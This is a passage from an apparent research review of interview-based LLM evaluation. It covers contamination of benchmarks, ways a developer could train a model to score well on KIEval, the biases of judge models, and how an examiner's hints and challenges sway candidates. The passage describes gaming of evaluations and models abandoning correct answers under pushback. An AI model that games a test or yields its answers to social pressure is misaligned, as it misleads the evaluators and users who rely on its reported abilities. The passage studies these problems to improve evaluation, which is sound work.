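Results on DepthQA, the set of science questions, are mixed. OLMoE's advantage from the leak fell from 25 points to 3 after the questions were rewritten, but Zephyr's rose from 2 to 5. Zephyr's increase could be noise, because there was only one clean version of each model. It could also be real, because each rewritten question has the same reference solution as the original, and a model that has memorised the solution can recite the relevant facts.

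The experiment tests only the rewriting. The models answered one rewritten question each time, without feedback or follow-up questions. The makers of a fixed question set could use the same rewrites. Kim and colleagues do prompt their examiner to follow up a right answer on MATH by finding out whether the candidate understands the solution or has merely memorised it, but they didn't try this on the leaked models.

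Interviewing the OLMoE model trained on leaked problems would easily and directly test the idea behind knowledge interviews. That model solved about 70% of the original problems, while the version without the leak solved 8%, so most of its right answers must come from memory. If follow-up questions expose memorised answers, the model should fail many of them after giving those right answers. If it can explain the steps it has memorised, follow-up questions about the solution aren't enough to expose a leak.

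### When new questions are not new enough

The contaminated model in KIEval was trained on exact copies of the test questions. Real training data contains many looser versions, such as paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that these can lead a model to the right answer even after a developer removes the original question.

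In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test question, even if the wording was different. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. Standard filters look for matching text, and no single one removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

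They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves:

| Benchmark | Training material | Gain on the trained half (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| MBPP | Reworded duplicates | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| MuSR | Reworded duplicates | 19.7 to 21.5 | 20.0 to 21.9 |

MuSR is a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Training Olmo 3 on half of them helped just as much on the half it hadn't seen as on the half it had, but not on True Detective, a different set of mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on True Detective. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on reworded duplicates hardly helped and sometimes hurt.

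These were all fixed question sets, so the results apply to interviews only by analogy. Still, they suggest that exact copies may be the easiest kind of leak for an interview to resist. A follow-up question about an ARC-Challenge item is new, but it may resemble the item enough for a model trained on many variants to benefit. Recent questions have the same problem, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites earlier studies to argue that a recent publication date doesn't prove a test is uncontaminated.

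Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test of changing the questions. They compared 20 ways of updating a benchmark, from swapping in synonyms to writing new questions that apply or analyse the same material. The five benchmarks included ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which both supply seed questions for KIEval. No method made all five benchmarks significantly more resistant to leaks than they were with unchanged questions. This is a demanding standard, since a method could help on four benchmarks and still fail it.

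Resistance is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result before and after a leak. Suppose a clean model gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right out of five, and after a leak it gets 3, 4 and 5 right. Its accuracy is 60% both times, but four of the five results have changed, so resistance is only 0.2. A fall in the leaked model's score isn't enough to show that an update worked, because the aim is to recover what the clean model would have scored. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) reports that a small code model's score declined on a changed version of the benchmark it had trained on, but harder questions or damage to the model could also cause a decline.

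Sun and colleagues didn't test interviews, but KIEval's result is less impressive by their standard. A fully resistant test would have given the leaked models about the same score as the control, unless the leak had actually made them worse. KIEval scored them 10 to 15 points lower.

### Training for the interview itself

The leaks so far involved benchmark questions. A developer could also train a model for the interview. KIEval makes this fairly easy because its benchmarks, code and prompts are public, and its fixed random seed selects the same seed questions each time. Follow-up questions depend on the candidate, but a developer controls the candidate and can run the whole interview in advance.

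The opening question is the most predictable, because for a given seed question it can vary only with the candidate's answer. If the candidate gives only the letter of an option and the examiner's output is repeatable, there are at most four possible openings per seed question, or 800 for a benchmark with 200 seed questions. A model that has memorised the right options needs to prepare for only 200 openings. The reply to the opening makes up 29% of the score in a full session.

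Later questions are harder to predict because they depend on the model's earlier replies. But a developer could generate many practice interviews, have a stronger model write the replies, and train a model on the transcripts. Yu and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-4 as examiner and judge at about $27 for 1,000 rounds, so cost is not a major obstacle. Published transcripts could have the same effect by accident if they end up in training data.

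Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can be trained to score higher on KIEval. The closest evidence is the MT-Bench experiment, in which training on 80 examples with good answers was enough to raise the MT-Bench score by 45%. The KIEval score did not rise, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of resilience, but the model had been trained for a different test. The equivalent experiment would be to train a model on KIEval sessions and interview it again, first on the same seed questions and then on new ones.

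Some of this training would be legitimate, because a model that learns to explain science over five rounds of hard questions has learned something useful. It becomes a problem if the model learns only what one examiner tends to ask and what one judge scores highly. Interviewing the model on another subject, with a different examiner and judge, would help to distinguish the two cases. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a related control benchmark next to the main one.

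Testers can keep some seed questions private to guard against memorised answers, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends for benchmark items. This works less well for models that run on their developer's servers, because the developer receives every question the testers ask. Unless the developer agrees not to keep or train on the seed questions, they are secret only until the first interview, and testers need new ones for the next model.

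## Whether the judge's scores can be trusted

An interview score depends on the judge's ratings, even when the candidate has never seen the questions. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. KIEval's judge did well on this test, but the candidates were weak by today's standards and people rated only one answer per conversation. Judges do much worse on very hard questions.

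### How closely judges agree with people

Yu and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from all five benchmarks and all seven candidates, and took one round from each. Three people independently rated the candidate's reply from 1 to 4, and their average served as the human score. The table shows how closely some automatic scores followed it:

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
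| MT-Bench's judge | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| KIEval, conciseness aspect | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| KIEval, accuracy aspect | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| KIEval, overall | 0.81 | 0.79 |

ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a reply shares with a reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote in this case. Text matching works badly here, as it usually does with open questions.

MT-Bench's judge is a stronger competitor. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence intervals for correlation with human ratings are roughly 0.74 to 0.87 for KIEval and 0.36 to 0.65 for MT-Bench, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Both methods used GPT-4 Turbo to rate the same replies, so the difference must come from how they prompt it. The human raters used KIEval's scoring guide and its four-point scale, while MT-Bench has its own instructions and a ten-point scale. Part of KIEval's lead probably comes from the people and the model following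 the same guide.

All three raters co-wrote the paper. They hadn't seen the models' outputs before, but they knew the method and presumably agreed with its standard for a good answer. Yu and colleagues don't say whether the raters could see which model had written a reply. No three people are experts in all 57 MMLU subjects, so the raters and the judge may sometimes have accepted the same plausible error.

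Rating a single round made the comparison with MT-Bench fair, but it left out much of what a judge does in an interview. The study would not detect a judge that misses a contradiction between rounds 2 and 5 of a full session, or one that keeps giving high ratings because it gave one at the start.

The correlation was also higher because the candidates ranged from GPT-3.5 to MPT 7B, whose answers are often easy to tell apart. If the true differences between replies were half as large and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.81 would fall to about 0.57. The correlation for a group of similar models is likely to be closer to the lower figure.

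Bai and colleagues ran a comparable check on Language-Model-as-an-Examiner. People scored 300 answers to 100 of GPT-4's questions and compared the answers to each question in pairs. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.633 with the human scores, about twice that of the best text-matching measure. GPT-4 preferred the same answer as the human rater in 85.3% of the pairs.

Many of these pairs were easy to judge, though. The answers came from models chosen at random from the eight candidates, and GPT-4 scored two of them, ChatGPT and Vicuna, far above the other six. If all eight were equally likely to be picked, about 43% of the pairs had one answer from the top two models and one from the other six. If GPT-4 agreed with people on all of those pairs, it agreed on only about 74% of the rest.

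### Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude

A second judge can show how much a score depends on the first one. Yu and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score three candidates' interviews on ARC-Challenge, with the same examiner and the same prompt for the judge:

| Candidate | Overall, GPT-4 Turbo | Overall, Claude | Accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy, Claude | Conciseness, GPT-4 Turbo | Conciseness, Claude |
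|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.1 | 96.4 | 81.9 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.4 | 91.0 | 70.6 | 90.9 | 71.7 | 85.2 |

Both judges rank the three candidates in the same overall order, but two random rankings would agree one time in six. GPT-4 Turbo scores GPT-3.5 above Llama 2 70B by 11.4 points, while Claude scores it higher by only 2.3. On accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo's gap is 12.7 points and Claude's is 0.3. Claude's scores for these two candidates differ by a large amount only on conciseness.

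This weakens one of KIEval's main findings, that interviews reveal a gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B that benchmarks miss. If Claude's scores are right, the two models have similar knowledge of science, as their similar benchmark accuracy suggests, and the main difference is that GPT-3.5 writes more concisely. If GPT-4 Turbo's scores are right, Claude missed many of Llama's errors. Claude's scores were also so close to the maximum that they left little room to separate the top two candidates.

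Yu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to how Claude handles system prompts and say this doesn't affect their conclusions. That is too optimistic, since the size of the gap is one of their results. Having Claude rate the 100 replies that people have already rated would be an easy way to find out which judge is better.

The reported correlation between the two judges is 0.822, but it covers only 18 pairs of scores, from six measures for each of three candidates. These pairs are far from independent. If both judges rate everyone higher for relevance than for conciseness, that alone raises the correlation, even if they disagree about which candidate is better. The figure is therefore little help in predicting whether a new judge would rank seven or twenty candidates the same way.

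### Long answers and familiar ones

Judges have two well-known biases. They tend to score long answers higher than the content deserves and to favour their own answers or those of related models.

Kim and colleagues tested for a bias toward longer answers on DepthQA, the science questions with reference solutions. When a judge scored a single answer, the correlation between length and score was 0.37, so length accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores. The correlation weakened as the candidates received feedback and revised their answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that interviewing could reduce the bias.

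The correlation between answer length and score may have weakened because nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, which left little variation for length to explain. After two rounds of feedback, five of the six candidates had at least 95% of their facts right, and GPT-4o had 99.9%. Some of the original correlation may also have been legitimate, because longer answers can be better. A direct test would be to pad an answer without changing its content and see whether the score rises, first for a single answer and then for one late in an interview.

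The result also comes from rounds of feedback and revision, which KIEval doesn't have. KIEval deals with length more simply, by limiting replies to 200 words and scoring conciseness. That should reduce the bias, but it may also penalise a candidate for details that a knowledge test ought to reward.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that gives itself high scores may give every model high scores. Suppose judge A gives itself 90 and candidate C 80, while judge B gives A 84 and C 78. A's score for C is 2 points higher than B's, but its score for itself is 6 points higher, so general leniency explains only 2 of those 6 points.

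KIEval's scores may reflect such a preference. GPT-4 Turbo scored the two Llama models 12 and 17 points lower than Claude did, but scored GPT-3.5, which also comes from OpenAI, only 3 points lower. This pattern could also appear without favouritism, because GPT-4 Turbo gave GPT-3.5 a score of 95.5 out of 100, so Claude's score could be at most 4.5 points higher.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models interview themselves and one another. Only Llama 3.1 70B gave itself higher scores than the other examiners did, and the effect on the rankings was negligible. On MATH follow-up questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave other candidates higher scores too, so it may have asked easier questions. These interviews all had reference solutions, which leave a judge less room for favouritism.

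The bias is clearer when judges have no answer key. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models judge answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, without seeing the key. They compared the share of answers each judge accepted with the share that was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers most, OpenAI's reasoning models overrated one another's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model's. Comparing the judgments with each model's true accuracy distinguished Gemini's self-preference from Claude's general leniency.

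### When the candidate is as good as the judge

Yu and colleagues assume that the judge is more capable than the candidate, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This was reasonable when GPT-4 Turbo judged Llama 2, but it fails for the best model available, since no stronger model exists to judge it.

A weaker judge adds bias to the scores as well as noise, so it can rank a worse candidate above a better one. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10 of 100 facts. A candidate that shares all its beliefs, including the ten wrong ones, scores 100, while one that knows all 100 facts scores 90. A second judge with the same misconceptions would give the same scores.

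A decent reply to this worry is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Nie and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3 answered only about 20% of the questions correctly, but correctly judged other models' answers about 65% of the time. As models improved, their ability to check answers grew faster than their ability to produce them.

The 65% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the answers were wrong. In the main comparison of judging methods, only about 65 of 500 answers were right, so a judge that rejected everything would have had an accuracy of 87%. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Nie and colleagues report:

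| Judge | Answers accepted | Of these, right | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 6 |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 14 |
| o3, three-stage check | 71 | 22 | 42 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three-stage check, both must accept | 40 | 16 | 49 |

In the three-stage check, the judge first works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real one. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally decides whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each stage three times and rejects the answer after any negative verdict. This rejects most of the wrong answers, but also most of the right ones. Even for the strictest judge in the table, 24 of the 40 answers it accepted were wrong, and its accuracy of 85.4% was slightly lower than it would have been if it had rejected every answer.

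Nie and colleagues then applied the three-stage check to 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Many are research-level problems in mathematics and science. The check passed 75 answers by o3-pro, the best candidate. Experts had examined 46 of these by September 2025 and accepted 4. Across all candidates, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. Experts accepted an answer to 10 of the 91 questions they had checked. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, and the judges didn't detect this.

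Wrong answers are overrepresented among those the experts checked, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. If all 29 of o3-pro's unchecked answers were right, 44% of its passing answers would be right, and if none were, 5% would be. Even at 44%, the check would have passed more of o3-pro's wrong answers than right ones.

Most knowledge interviews are much easier to judge than this. GPT-4 Turbo had answered every KIEval seed question correctly, and follow-up questions about school science are easier than research problems. But interviews with the best models need much harder questions, which brings them closer to the conditions in which these judges failed.

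Today's judges are better than o3, but a judge can also appear to improve because the candidates do. The strictest judge in the table accepted about 25% of the right answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same and a candidate were right 74% of the time, as Claude Fable 5.2 was on this exam with tools, the share of accepted answers that were right would rise from 40% to 93%, even though the judge would be no better at recognising errors. It might be worse, since a strong candidate's errors are usually harder to spot.

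A judge's ability to answer questions is also an imperfect guide to its ability to mark answers. With a simple prompt, o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging answers but worse at producing them. KIEval's filter keeps only the seed questions that the judge answers correctly, so it tests answering, which is related to marking but not the same skill. A better test would give the judge answers already known to be right or wrong, including some with subtle errors, and measure how often it accepts each kind.

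Poor judges may also get the ranking wrong. Nie and colleagues ranked five candidates with six judges, and four of the five came first under at least one judge. Only the best judge, o3 with the three-stage check, reproduced the true order. They advise against building leaderboards from judges' verdicts without human checks.

### Several judges

One remedy is to use more judges. Bai and colleagues propose peer examination, in which each model in turn asks its own questions and scores the other models' answers. The models' results then count as votes. They tried this with GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Vicuna 13B. This method limits the influence of any one model's preferences and doesn't require any model to be the best at everything.

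Voting helps less when the judges make the same errors. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right 80% of the time. Models trained on similar text probably share many misconceptions, so the majority's accuracy is likely to be between these two figures.

Adding weak judges can make the result worse. If a judge that is right 90% of the time votes with four independent judges that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Nie and colleagues similarly found that, with a more detailed prompt, o3 alone gave the right verdict on 70.6% of answers, but a majority vote of five models, including o3, did so on only 45.0%. Requiring all five to accept an answer raised this to 78.6%, but the group then rejected two thirds of the correct answers.

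*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a committee of judges that discuss their verdicts. Two candidate models debate a question over three rounds, criticising each other's answers and asking each other follow-up questions. The judges are the five highest-ranked models, excluding the debaters and any model from the same family as either debater. Each judge names a winner or a tie and gives reasons. It then reads the other judges' verdicts and may change its own before the majority decides.

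Discussion between judges raised the chance that two of them agreed from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% for human raters on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues conclude that discussion brings the judgments up to human quality. But agreement after discussion is weak evidence of quality, because judges may change their verdicts just to match the others. A better test would use questions with known answers and count how often discussion corrects a wrong verdict and how often it overturns a right one.

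The other evidence is a comparison with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. For nine models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.917 with discussion between the judges and 0.883 without it. With so few models, this difference could easily be chance. It also measures only the benefit of discussion. The comparison doesn't include a judge working alone, so it gives no direct evidence that five judges are better than one good one.

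Leaving related models off the judging committee is a good precaution against favouritism, but it makes the problem of weak judges worse at the top of the ranking. When the two best models debate, every judge ranks below both.

The debate may partly make up for this, because the opponent can point out errors that the judge would have missed. In one debate, Yi 34B miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Its opponent, Claude 3 Haiku, identified the mistakes and asked about "BANANA", which Yi also got wrong. A judge could follow this criticism without solving the problem first. Removing the debates lowered the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.917 to 0.867, which is weak evidence that they help. But debate also rewards skill in arguing, so a persuasive candidate could mislead a weak judge.

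### Outcomes that are easier to check

Another approach leaves less to the judge's opinion. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual interview by having the candidate ask the questions. The judge holds a hidden solution and may reply only "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". The candidate has 20 turns to test its ideas and submit an answer, which the judge marks as correct or incorrect.

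They used this format for 46 logic puzzles and 52 hard mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam. The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, was also one of the six candidates. It came first in mathematics with 76.9%, two problems ahead of GPT-5 mini with 73.1%.

Yue and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with other judges. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge, DeepSeek V3.2 between 34.6% and 48.1%, and Kimi K2 between 32.7% and 38.5%. Gemini was clearly ahead with every judge, but DeepSeek's 13.5-point range is large for a test in which every judge has the solution. The judge can affect the result both by how it marks the final answer and by giving a misleading reply earlier in the interview. The repeated test didn't include Grok as a candidate, so Grok's narrow win may have depended on being its own judge.

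Results varied more when the judge had to rate quality. In another task, the candidates rebuilt a web page from a description and yes-or-no feedback, and a judge scored the result on qualities such as layout and style. Grok scored 57.2 with one judge and 31.3 with another, while GPT-5 mini scored 58.1 and 42.2. The four candidates ranked in the same order with both judges, but GPT-5 mini's lead over Grok grew from 1 point to 11. The model that wrote the descriptions changed along with the judge, so not all of this difference comes from scoring.

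Yue and colleagues also had the models play poker, which needs no judge because the player who wins the most chips is the winner. This removes the judge's bias but adds luck. Gemini won an average of 31.8 chips per hand and Grok 27.9, but the standard deviations across the ten tables were 42 and 54 chips, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Poker also tests strategy under uncertainty, which has little to do with knowledge of medicine or physics.

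Knowledge interviews can include questions whose answers software can check. After a candidate explains the seasons, the examiner could ask it to predict the day length at a given latitude and date, and software could compare the answer with an astronomical table. A candidate that gave a fluent but wrong explanation would probably get some of these predictions wrong. These questions have the same weakness as other short-answer questions, but they give the tester a score that doesn't depend on the judge. If a candidate's explanations are rated highly but its predictions are wrong, a person should read the transcript.

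## How the examiner's mistakes and hints change the result

Everything the examiner writes becomes part of the candidate's input, so a second judge can rescore a finished conversation but can't undo the examiner's influence on the answers. If the examiner wrongly objects to a good answer, the candidate may replace it with a bad one, which the judge will correctly mark down. If the examiner reveals the answer, the candidate can repeat it and get full marks.

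A fixed question set can contain faulty questions too, but every candidate gets the same ones, and its makers can later drop a bad question and recalculate the scores. A faulty remark in round 2 of an interview affects only one candidate, and the later rounds build on it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) similarly argues that a language model playing the user is part of the measuring apparatus, because it writes the user's turns during the test.

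### How often the examiner is wrong

Kim and colleagues checked feedback as well as rewritten questions and follow-ups, for three examiners. The table shows the percentage of each examiner's output that they accepted, with at least 100 samples for each figure:

| Examiner | Rewritten questions | Feedback | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84 | 73.5 | 85 |
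| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 58.1 | 62 |

Giving feedback was the hardest task for all three examiners. The feedback had to fit the candidate's last answer, agree with the reference solution and not reveal the correct answer. GPT-4o failed in 23 of 162 cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 44 of 105. These figures are approximate because the human checkers didn't always agree (kappa 0.65). GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current examiners presumably make fewer errors.

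GPT-4o's faulty feedback mostly criticised things the candidate had got right, repeated the same points turn after turn, or treated the reference solution as the only correct one. Suppose a problem asks how many handshakes six people exchange if each pair shakes hands once. The reference solution multiplies 6 by 5 and halves the result, while the candidate adds 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both get 15, but an examiner that accepts only the reference solution may ask the candidate to rethink a correct method.

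Kim and colleagues note that mistaken feedback from the examiner may increase the number of turns needed to solve a problem. More seriously, it could lead a candidate to give up a correct step. The damage is probably greatest for candidates that use unusual methods, which may include some of the best candidates.

GPT-4o's faulty follow-up questions were about points the candidate hadn't yet addressed or about minor details. These mistakes are less harmful because they mostly waste a round.

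### Errors that cluster in the same sessions

An examiner that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get both of the first two turns right 81% of the time and all of the first three right 73% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore expected the share of error-free sessions to fall by about 9 points by the second turn and 18 by the third, but it fell by only 1.6 and 4 points.

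Their explanation is that early errors influence later ones, which makes the errors correlated. Some problems may also be hard for the examiner, so that it misjudges every attempt at them even though the first error doesn't cause the next. Correcting the first error by hand and checking the examiner's next turn would help distinguish the two explanations.

Long sessions don't get steadily worse. If GPT-4o's feedback is right 85.8% of the time in the first turn and that falls by 1.6 percentage points in the second, feedback that starts out right stays right about 98% of the time. But when a session starts badly, further rounds probably won't correct it.

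If the examiner is equally accurate in both turns, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.87 between being right in one turn and being right in the other. If the same correlation held between all five rounds of a session, 1,000 rounds from 200 sessions would average out the examiner's errors only about as well as 220 independent rounds. Testers who want to reduce this noise would therefore do better to add seed questions before adding rounds.

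Adding seed questions doesn't correct the examiner's systematic errors. An examiner that always rejects a certain method will penalise the same candidates in every session.

### What a hint adds to the score

The table shows the percentage of rewritten MATH problems that the candidates in LLM-as-an-Interviewer had solved by each attempt, with feedback after every failure. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of first-attempt failures that the candidate had solved by the third attempt.

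| Candidate | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 8.8 | 22.2 | 34.8 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 20 |

GPT-3.5 gained more points from the feedback than GPT-4o (26 versus 19) because it had far more failures to recover from. It recovered a smaller share of them, and GPT-4o's remaining problems were probably harder too, so the larger gain doesn't mean GPT-3.5 made better use of the feedback.

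Kim and colleagues report that feedback generally brings the candidates closer together, because the weaker ones improve more. They give the standard deviation of the six candidates' scores as 16.1 points before feedback and 12.6 after. Recalculating it from the scores in the same table gives a smaller drop, from 14.4 to 13.4. Feedback also changed the ranking, with Llama 3.1 70B overtaking Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.1 8B dropping from fourth place to last.

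The first-attempt score is the best measure here of what a candidate can do alone. Later scores also reflect how well the candidate recovers after help and how much of the answer the examiner has given away.

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by marking the correct answer and the reference solution, both of which the examiner sees, as not to be disclosed. But the examiner is also told to make its hints progressively more specific, and a hint can reveal most of the solution without stating the answer. In one published example, the examiner tells the candidate to evaluate the power first, then subtract, then multiply and divide, and finally add the constant, which leaves only the arithmetic.

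Even a request to try again gives the model information, because the examiner makes it only after a wrong answer. On a four-option question, ruling out one option raises the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 33%. This matters less for MATH, where the possible answers are almost unlimited.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of a hint from the effect of learning that an answer was wrong. After a wrong answer, some candidates would learn only that it was wrong, and others would also get a hint. The difference between the two groups' results would measure the value of the hint. Both groups would then attempt a new problem that requires the same method, without help. Candidates who got the hint should solve it if they learned the method, but not if they only picked up the answer to the first problem.

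Every model tested also needs to get the same amount of help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for language models, describes a benchmark called RECODE-H with five levels of feedback. Richer feedback significantly improved GPT-5's performance. A score after hints is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much information the hints gave.

### An examiner that gives out code

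Hints play a larger role in the programming test that Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*. They used 55 tasks from the DevAI benchmark and wrote a reference solution for each. The candidate writes a complete program and the framework runs it. The examiner compares the program and any error messages with the reference solution and writes hints. The candidate revises and resubmits the program until the examiner finds that it meets all the requirements or the attempts run out.

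Each task has a list of requirements, some of which depend on others. In one task, the program must load a set of tweets, clean them, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. A requirement counts only if the program also meets the ones it depends on:

score = (requirements met whose prerequisites are also met) / (all requirements)

A hint about an early step can raise the score a lot. Suppose a candidate gets every step right except loading the tweets. All the other steps depend on that one, so the candidate scores 0 out of 5. If the examiner then supplies the code for loading the tweets, the score rises to 5 out of 5.

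The examiner often supplies such code. Its general instructions call for minimal hints, but its detailed guidelines tell it to provide the code that downloads the dataset and, if the candidate repeats a mistake, code from the reference solution. The candidates improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment, which Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute partly to the reference material in the hints.

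This help is defensible. In one session, the examiner told o4-mini, a model from OpenAI, that a column of the data was called "Spam/Ham", not "Category". Knowing that name has little to do with programming skill, but without it the candidate can't show whether it can do the rest. The guided score is a useful measure of what the candidate can do once an obstacle is gone, as long as readers don't mistake it for its unaided ability.

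Experts gave 100 hints written by GPT-4.1-mini an average rating of 4.32 out of 5. This is good evidence that the hints were useful, but it doesn't rule out leaks, since a hint that gives away the solution can be very useful.

The hints didn't help every candidate. With GPT-4.1-mini as the examiner, the average percentage of requirements met changed as follows:

| Candidate | Without hints | With hints |
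|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

GPT-3.5's sharp drop in score probably has little to do with programming knowledge. The candidate had to resubmit the whole program after each hint, and Rontogiannis and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had trouble keeping track of earlier changes and producing complete solutions. The other models' score changes are less certain. If the published standard deviations describe variation between tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's drop and o4-mini's gain are each only about two standard errors.

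When GPT-4o-mini was the examiner, most candidates gained very little, which Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute to weaker hints. A candidate's apparent ability to use feedback therefore depends on which model gives it.

The reference solutions were also imperfect. According to the judge, they met 92.6% of the requirements, and 41 of the 55 passed completely. Some of the failures came from missing datasets or the judge's mistakes. But when a reference solution is wrong, an examiner that trusts it will push a correct candidate towards the same error.

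### When the examiner doubts a correct answer

Even without hints, an examiner's questions can lead the candidate. KIEval's prompt warns the examiner that the candidate is probably wrong, which is usually false when a strong candidate answers easy questions. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 92.7% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. An examiner given this warning may ask "Are you sure the tilt matters more than the distance from the Sun?" when "How does the tilt cause the seasons?" would test the same knowledge without suggesting a mistake.

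Yu and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this wording, but other experiments show that a challenge alone can change answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, put multiple-choice questions to four small open models. After each answer, right or wrong, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. The table shows some of the results, with the change in accuracy in percentage points:

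| Candidate and benchmark | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

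The two OLMo-2 changes are small and could be due to chance, but both Qwen3 models clearly gained from the challenge when they had enough space to reason. They corrected far fewer errors when their replies were short. This may be a problem for KIEval, which limits replies to 200 words. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee cut replies off at the limit, while a candidate that knows the limit can plan a short answer.

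If a model's accuracy before the challenge is a, and it abandons a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge helps if a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3 4B on MMLU with long replies, that threshold is 76%.

The same challenge can therefore help a weak candidate and hurt a strong one. If two candidates both had Qwen3 4B's rates, but one started with an accuracy of 90% and the other with 50%, they would score 82% and 65% after the challenge. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 17 even though neither had learned anything. Real candidates have different rates, and a model's rates can vary between tests. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3 4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers. Still, an examiner that challenges every answer may make candidates look more alike than they are.

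Even when Qwen3 4B had assigned a right answer a probability of at least 90%, it gave up that answer in 11.3% of cases with long replies. A system prompt telling the model not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference, although Lee tried this only with short replies.

On MMLU, OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only about a fifth of its correct answers. A judge that reads the whole reply might mark such a model down for incoherence even if its final answer is correct.

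The wording of a challenge also affects whether a model keeps a correct answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) compared three ways for a user to question an answer, and DeepSeek kept 56.6%, 61.1% or 69.1% of its correct answers depending on the wording. An examiner that improvises will vary its wording, so some candidates may get more of the challenges that make models abandon correct answers.

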